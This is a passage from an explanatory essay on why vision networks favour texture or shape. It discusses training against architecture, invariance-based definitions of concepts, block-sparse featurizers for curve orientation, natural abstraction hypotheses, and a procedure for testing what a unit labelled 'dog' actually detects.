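This account fits ImageNet well if small patterns are easier to extract from its photographs than large shapes. It also fits Fel and colleagues' finding that complex features become available later in training. But Hermann and Lampinen's networks preferred shape to texture, the opposite of what happens on ImageNet, so testing the account requires separately measuring which feature is easier to extract in each collection of images. Otherwise, the account could explain either preference after the fact.

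### How much is left for the architecture

Training explains most of the measured differences in texture and shape bias, and it can push networks in either direction. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports extreme texture bias after training on shuffled 28-pixel patches and extreme shape bias after training on stylised images. Replacing convolution with local attention moved shape bias by only three points.

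That comparison somewhat favours training, because researchers designed many of the training methods to change shape bias, while most of the alternative architectures still build large features from small neighbourhoods. The two explanations also overlap, because how easily a network can extract a feature depends on both its architecture and the images. Convolution therefore matters even if the training data determines the outcome. Kayyam's small CNNs preferred gratings and dots to outlines, whereas Hermann and Lampinen's CNNs preferred shapes to textures, so convolution alone doesn't determine which features a network prefers.

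The evidence that the architecture is responsible would be stronger if a CNN still couldn't use large arrangements after training that rewarded using them. The hidden shapes come close to testing this, and even the ResNet-50 with nearly human shape bias missed almost two thirds of them. But the best standard vision transformer in the comparison named only 17%, so convolution is probably not the main obstacle there either.

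## What the differences say about learned visual concepts

The same architecture can rely on texture or shape, depending on its training, but this doesn't tell us how a learned concept of a texture differs from a learned concept of a shape. We can compare them by treating a concept as the set of images that a network treats alike. For a unit, this might be every image that activates it to at least half its maximum, and for a whole network, every image that gets the same label. The set depends only on the network and the threshold, so we can define it without first classifying it as a texture, a shape or something else.

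### Sixteen squares of one picture

If you cut a photograph of a teapot into a 4×4 grid, there are 16!, or about 2.1 × 10¹³, ways to put the squares back. A representation that adds up features from each square, ignoring their order, is the same for every arrangement, so if one arrangement belongs to the set, they all do. Many pictures made of other squares also belong to it, because their features add up to the same total.

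A concept of the teapot's shape has to exclude nearly all these arrangements. If six of the squares show only blank wall, swapping them with each other has no visible effect, so 6! = 720 arrangements, or one in 29 billion, look like the original.

The shape concept isn't necessarily the smaller set, though. If ten points along the teapot's outline can each move up to two pixels in each direction, each point has 5 × 5 = 25 possible positions. That gives 25¹⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, combinations, most of which look like a slightly bent teapot. This is more than 16!, even before counting changes to the teapot's position, size or surface.

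The two sets differ more in structure than in size. A series of small movements can turn one bent teapot into any other, and every picture along the way is still a teapot. Swapping two squares changes the picture abruptly, and a picture halfway through the swap, with each square half faded into the other, may not belong to the set. Cadena and colleagues' two invariance indices measure a version of this difference in single units.

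This also applies when the squares are large. In a close-up of a giraffe's coat, for example, each grid square could hold roughly one whole patch.

| Change to the picture | Giraffe's coat, as a texture | Teapot, as a shape |
|---|---|---|
| Whole patches or parts trade places | stays in the set | leaves the set |
| Everything bends slightly | stays | stays |
| Another surface replaces the original one | leaves | stays |
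| Only half of the picture remains | stays | usually leaves |

The difference between texture and shape units is less clear for changes in size. A texture unit can be less tolerant of these changes than a shape unit. In VGG-19, for example, the grid unit that Cadena and colleagues found was less tolerant than their circle unit.

### Three accounts of the difference

If texture is shape at a fine scale, as Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine, the two differ only in degree. This would explain why networks learn texture so readily, because fine structure covers many more pixels than an object's boundary does and a network's first layers detect small features. It also fits the observation that led Geirhos to the conflict experiment, which was that a little noise ruins the local structure of a picture, while hiding an object's outline takes much more. Networks trained on repainted images, which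 had learned to use larger patterns, coped better with noise even though they had never trained on it.

But size can't explain why units with equally large receptive fields tolerate different changes. VGG-19's grid and circle units are in the same layer and both have fields 24 pixels wide, yet the grid can lie anywhere in the field, while the circle has to stay in place. The noise result also seems to be about size alone, since noise should leave the broad patches of a giraffe's coat about as intact as an outline. Kriegeskorte probably meant his remark as an aid to intuition. In the same article he points out that the architecture allows networks to combine local features into global patterns, but that ordinary training doesn't automatically make them do so.

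Defining texture by rearrangement leads to another account, that texture and shape representations differ in which changes they ignore, at any scale. This explains the grid and the circle, and how the same VGG-19 features can produce a jumbled face or an orderly one, depending on whether the statistics keep the features' relative positions. It doesn't explain why networks so often prefer fine patterns, which still requires the point about pixels and easy features.

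Classifying visual concepts by which image changes don't affect them also allows for more than two kinds, including brick walls and the mixed preferences of the two-part neurons in mouse cortex. Each combination of such changes defines a different kind of concept, and "texture" and "shape" are two of the simplest.

A test with a large texture, such as a giraffe's coat, would distinguish the two accounts. If only size matters, swapping whole patches of the coat should change a network's response about as much as swapping a teapot's spout and handle. If the ignored changes matter, the swap should hardly affect a network that has learned the coat. No study seems to have made this comparison. The closest evidence is that ResNet-50's activations stay similar when the same painted pieces are rearranged into a different animal. This shows that the network tolerates large-scale rearrangement, but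 a network that had never represented anything so large would behave the same way.

A more sceptical account is that texture and shape are human categories, and that there is no reason to expect networks to learn them. This best explains the results that are hard to fit into those categories. Noise-like metamers can produce the same late-layer activations as a photograph, so the images that a network classifies as teapots include many that no person would. Disabling one channel can change shape answers and texture answers about equally. Researchers also disagree about how to define texture.

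But some of the regularities don't depend on anyone's labels. Researchers wrote a circuit by hand from a geometric description, and it detects curves. Across VGG-19's units, those that tolerate shifts tend not to tolerate blends. If the distinction existed only in people's heads, there would be no reason to expect either result. The sceptical account is also hard to refute, because almost any finding is compatible with the claim that what networks learn doesn't match our categories.

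The account based on ignored changes seems the best supported, as long as we don't assume that every unit falls into one of two groups. The fine-scale account then explains which concepts a network is likely to learn first, and the sceptical account is mostly a warning about the names we give them.

### One direction or a family of directions

Images in the same set can differ in ways that a network may need to track. Curves, for example, can point in any direction. Each of InceptionV1's ten curve channels prefers one orientation, and Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to find further features for some of the orientations in between. These twenty or so features could be separate concepts or views of a single one.

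The simplest way to represent an orientation θ is with two numbers, (cos θ, sin θ), which trace a circle as the curve turns. A single direction with a cut-off responds only to orientations within one wedge of that circle. If each wedge is 30° wide, covering all the orientations takes twelve directions, and a researcher who examines them individually sees twelve detectors. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes this as sparse autoencoders "shattering" a curved structure into pieces that look unrelated.

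Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replaced single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on and off together:

**x** ≈ Σ𝑔 **z**𝑔 **D**𝑔

Here **D**𝑔 is the set of directions in block *g*, **z**𝑔 is a vector with only a few coordinates, and only a few blocks are active at once. The norm of **z**𝑔 measures how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates show which version it is. In InceptionV1, one block stayed active for drawn curves of every orientation, whereas each channel or sparse feature covers only a limited range of orientations.

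The block could use up to sixteen dimensions, far more than a circle needs. As a curve turns through 360°, some combinations of its coordinates in the block complete one cycle, others two or three. These three patterns account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variation. The two-cycle pattern has the same value for an arch and an upside-down arch, which may explain why some of InceptionV1's curve-related channels respond to both.

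Which images count as alike therefore depends on what later layers use from the block. A later unit that used only the two-cycle pattern would treat an arch and its inversion alike, while one that used only the block's overall strength would respond to curves of nearly any orientation. The same block could then help represent a teapot's outline or a texture of scattered curves. Similarly, a feature's position can matter to one later unit and not to another.

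Ten ordinary curve channels with overlapping ranges might produce a similar result, because a sum of such cycles can describe any smooth response to orientation, and the slow cycles usually dominate. Fel and colleagues compare their result with a null baseline because a large enough set of cycles can describe anything. The comparison still wouldn't show that InceptionV1's later layers use the block as a unit, since the block describes activity in the curve channels' own layer.

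A much simpler model, which Goodfire trained to predict the next image of a car in a valley, gives better evidence that a network can depend on a curved structure. The car's position lay along a curve in the model's activations. Moving the activations along that curve moved the car smoothly over the hill, while moving them in a straight line between two positions garbled the image or made the car jump. The circle of orientations shows why a straight path can fail. The midpoint between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is (0, 0), which represents no curve in the image.

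In DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues found that the average block used only about three dimensions, even when it could use sixteen. Blocks also gave a shorter description of the activations, even after counting the extra bits that both methods need for coordinates. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while specifying which 30 of 3,000 directions are active takes about 239.

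In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun tentatively conclude that most concepts in these models have two to four dimensions. One reason for caution is that a block may join several simple features that tend to occur together. For example, one DINOv3 block covers the parts of a hand holding an object, from the wrist to the fingertips. This could be one concept with internal coordinates or several parts that usually appear together. In a test on artificial data, blocks recovered the underlying structures far better than a sparse autoencoder did (*R*² of 0.93 to 0.97, against 0.53), but the data followed the same model that the block method assumes.

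Texture and shape concepts both seem to come in families. The curve block represents a small shape. In another block, from DINOv3, the surface changes gradually from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, so it looks more like a texture. The number of dimensions therefore doesn't distinguish texture from shape, although each dimension adds another way the concept can vary, which later layers may use or ignore.

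In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found families even among single directions. They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder that builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations. Among 32,000 directions in DINOv2, those most useful for separating objects from their backgrounds respond along contours, such as those of limbs or rooflines, and lie close together in a low-dimensional region. Those useful for judging depth respond to perspective lines, shadows or changes in the fineness of a texture, and most respond to a mixture of these. A texture in DINOv2 can therefore be evidence about a scene's layout, just as high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 use texture to find a boundary.

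Curve orientation is also relevant to a dispute about features. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent many of the quantities they compute as directions in activation space. The strong feature hypothesis extends this to everything that matters, so a full list of directions and what each one does would explain the network. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that researchers often state the idea too vaguely and fail to distinguish versions that differ greatly in plausibility. He later wrote that he should have been more confident and said in the title that the hypothesis is wrong.

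The curve block supports his doubts. Rotating its coordinate axes changes every individual direction but leaves the circle unchanged, so the two axes have no separate functions to list. A defender could answer that the ten curve channels are also directions, and that they passed their tests. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* takes a middle position, in which lines can represent a curved structure but each line gives only a partial view of it. The weaker hypothesis is compatible with either view, because the curved structure lies within the span of a few directions.

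### Texture and natural abstractions

If networks and people form the same concepts from the same world, a network's concepts should be easier to interpret. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a strong version of the idea that they do. He defines an abstraction as a compact summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. He proposes that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind and that a wide range of minds and machines converge on roughly the same ones. A classifier that labels a cat with elephant skin an elephant seems at first to be a counterexample.

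Yet texture fits his definition rather well. A standard example of a natural abstraction is the temperature of a gas, which summarises countless molecules and leaves out where each one is. The statistics of fur summarise individual hairs in the same way. People also have concepts of fur and brickwork, so a network that represents them has hardly departed from human concepts, although it differs from people in relying on fur to identify a cat.

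That choice also doesn't show that the network lacks a concept of shape. Probes can recover shape information from ResNet-50 even though it mostly follows texture. The concepts a network learns also depend on its training photographs and task. In a thought experiment, *Abstractions are not Natural* compares two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other has a black-and-white camera. If only the first develops a concept of blue, that is little evidence against the hypothesis, because the second never received colour information. Similarly, a network trained on tight crops of photographs gets little information about outlines.

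This defence can be taken too far, since one could attribute any difference to the data. Some possible result has to count against the hypothesis, such as a network still being unable to use arrangement after plenty of training that required it.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a weaker claim, that learners converge when they face similar data and pressures, much as sharks and dolphins have similar bodies. Its main example comes from Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions. An attack can make an ordinary classifier label an apple a "toaster" with changes that people barely notice. To make Fort and colleagues' classifiers label an elephant a dinosaur, an attack had to add features that people could recognise, such as green skin and spikes. The weaker claim fits the evidence on texture better, because ResNet-50's shape bias depends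 so much on its training.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) predicts that models will converge more as they learn from more data and more tasks, though it notes that different sensors may limit this. Classification on ImageNet is only one task. The computer scientist Sanja Fidler told Quanta Magazine that a classifier became better at identifying an object when her group also trained it to mark the pixels on the object's outline. More data alone seems to help less, since training ResNet-50 on a much larger collection of images did not change its texture bias.

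Recent measurements have weakened the case that models' representations broadly converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the usual similarity scores and found that representations increasingly match in which items are close neighbours, but not in their overall layout. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity between vision and language models reflects coarse overlap in meaning rather than fine structure.

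Two networks could agree perfectly about which images are neighbours even if one relied on texture and the other on shape. In ordinary photographs, cats have both cat fur and cat shapes, so a network that uses either cue will place cats near other cats. The two networks would group ordinary photographs in nearly the same way and differ only on unusual images, such as a cat with elephant skin or a picture of a cat cut into sixteen squares and shuffled. Agreement on natural images is therefore weak evidence that two networks, or a network and a person, share a concept.

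### Testing a unit labelled "dog"

The same problem affects anyone who labels a unit by its top images. If all of them show dogs, the unit could respond to fur, to a snout, or to a whole dog with its parts in place. More photographs of dogs won't help, since nearly all of them contain all three. A better test would take four steps:

1. Look at images from the whole range of the unit's activity. Gorton drew random examples from ten levels between zero and the maximum, because the top images alone can mislead.
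2. Take photographs of dogs that excite the unit and exchange the parts within its receptive field, cutting around the head and legs instead of through them.
3. Make the same cuts in other copies but put the parts back where they were, to measure the effect of the cuts themselves.
4. Keep the parts in place and replace the fur with another surface.

Suppose the unit's average response is 10 for the intact photographs, 9 after the cuts alone, 8 with the parts exchanged and 2 without the fur. "Dog fur" would then be a better label for the unit than "dog".

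| Response with parts exchanged | Response with fur replaced | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | dog fur |
| high | high | a dog's part, such as a snout, or several parts in any arrangement |
| low | high | the arrangement of a dog's body |
| low | low | a dog with both its shape and its fur, or a unit that any unusual change disrupts |

A map of where the unit is active can't replace this test. Fel and colleagues found directions in DINOv2 that are active everywhere except on the object, but only when the object is present. A map for such a "rabbit" feature would highlight the grass. Transformers are especially prone to this because they pass information between distant patches, but a late CNN unit can also have a receptive field that covers most of the image.

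Researchers can test those late units with Doshi and colleagues' existing pairs of painted animals. If a unit labelled "wolf" responds just as strongly when the same sixteen pieces form an elephant, the label is wrong.
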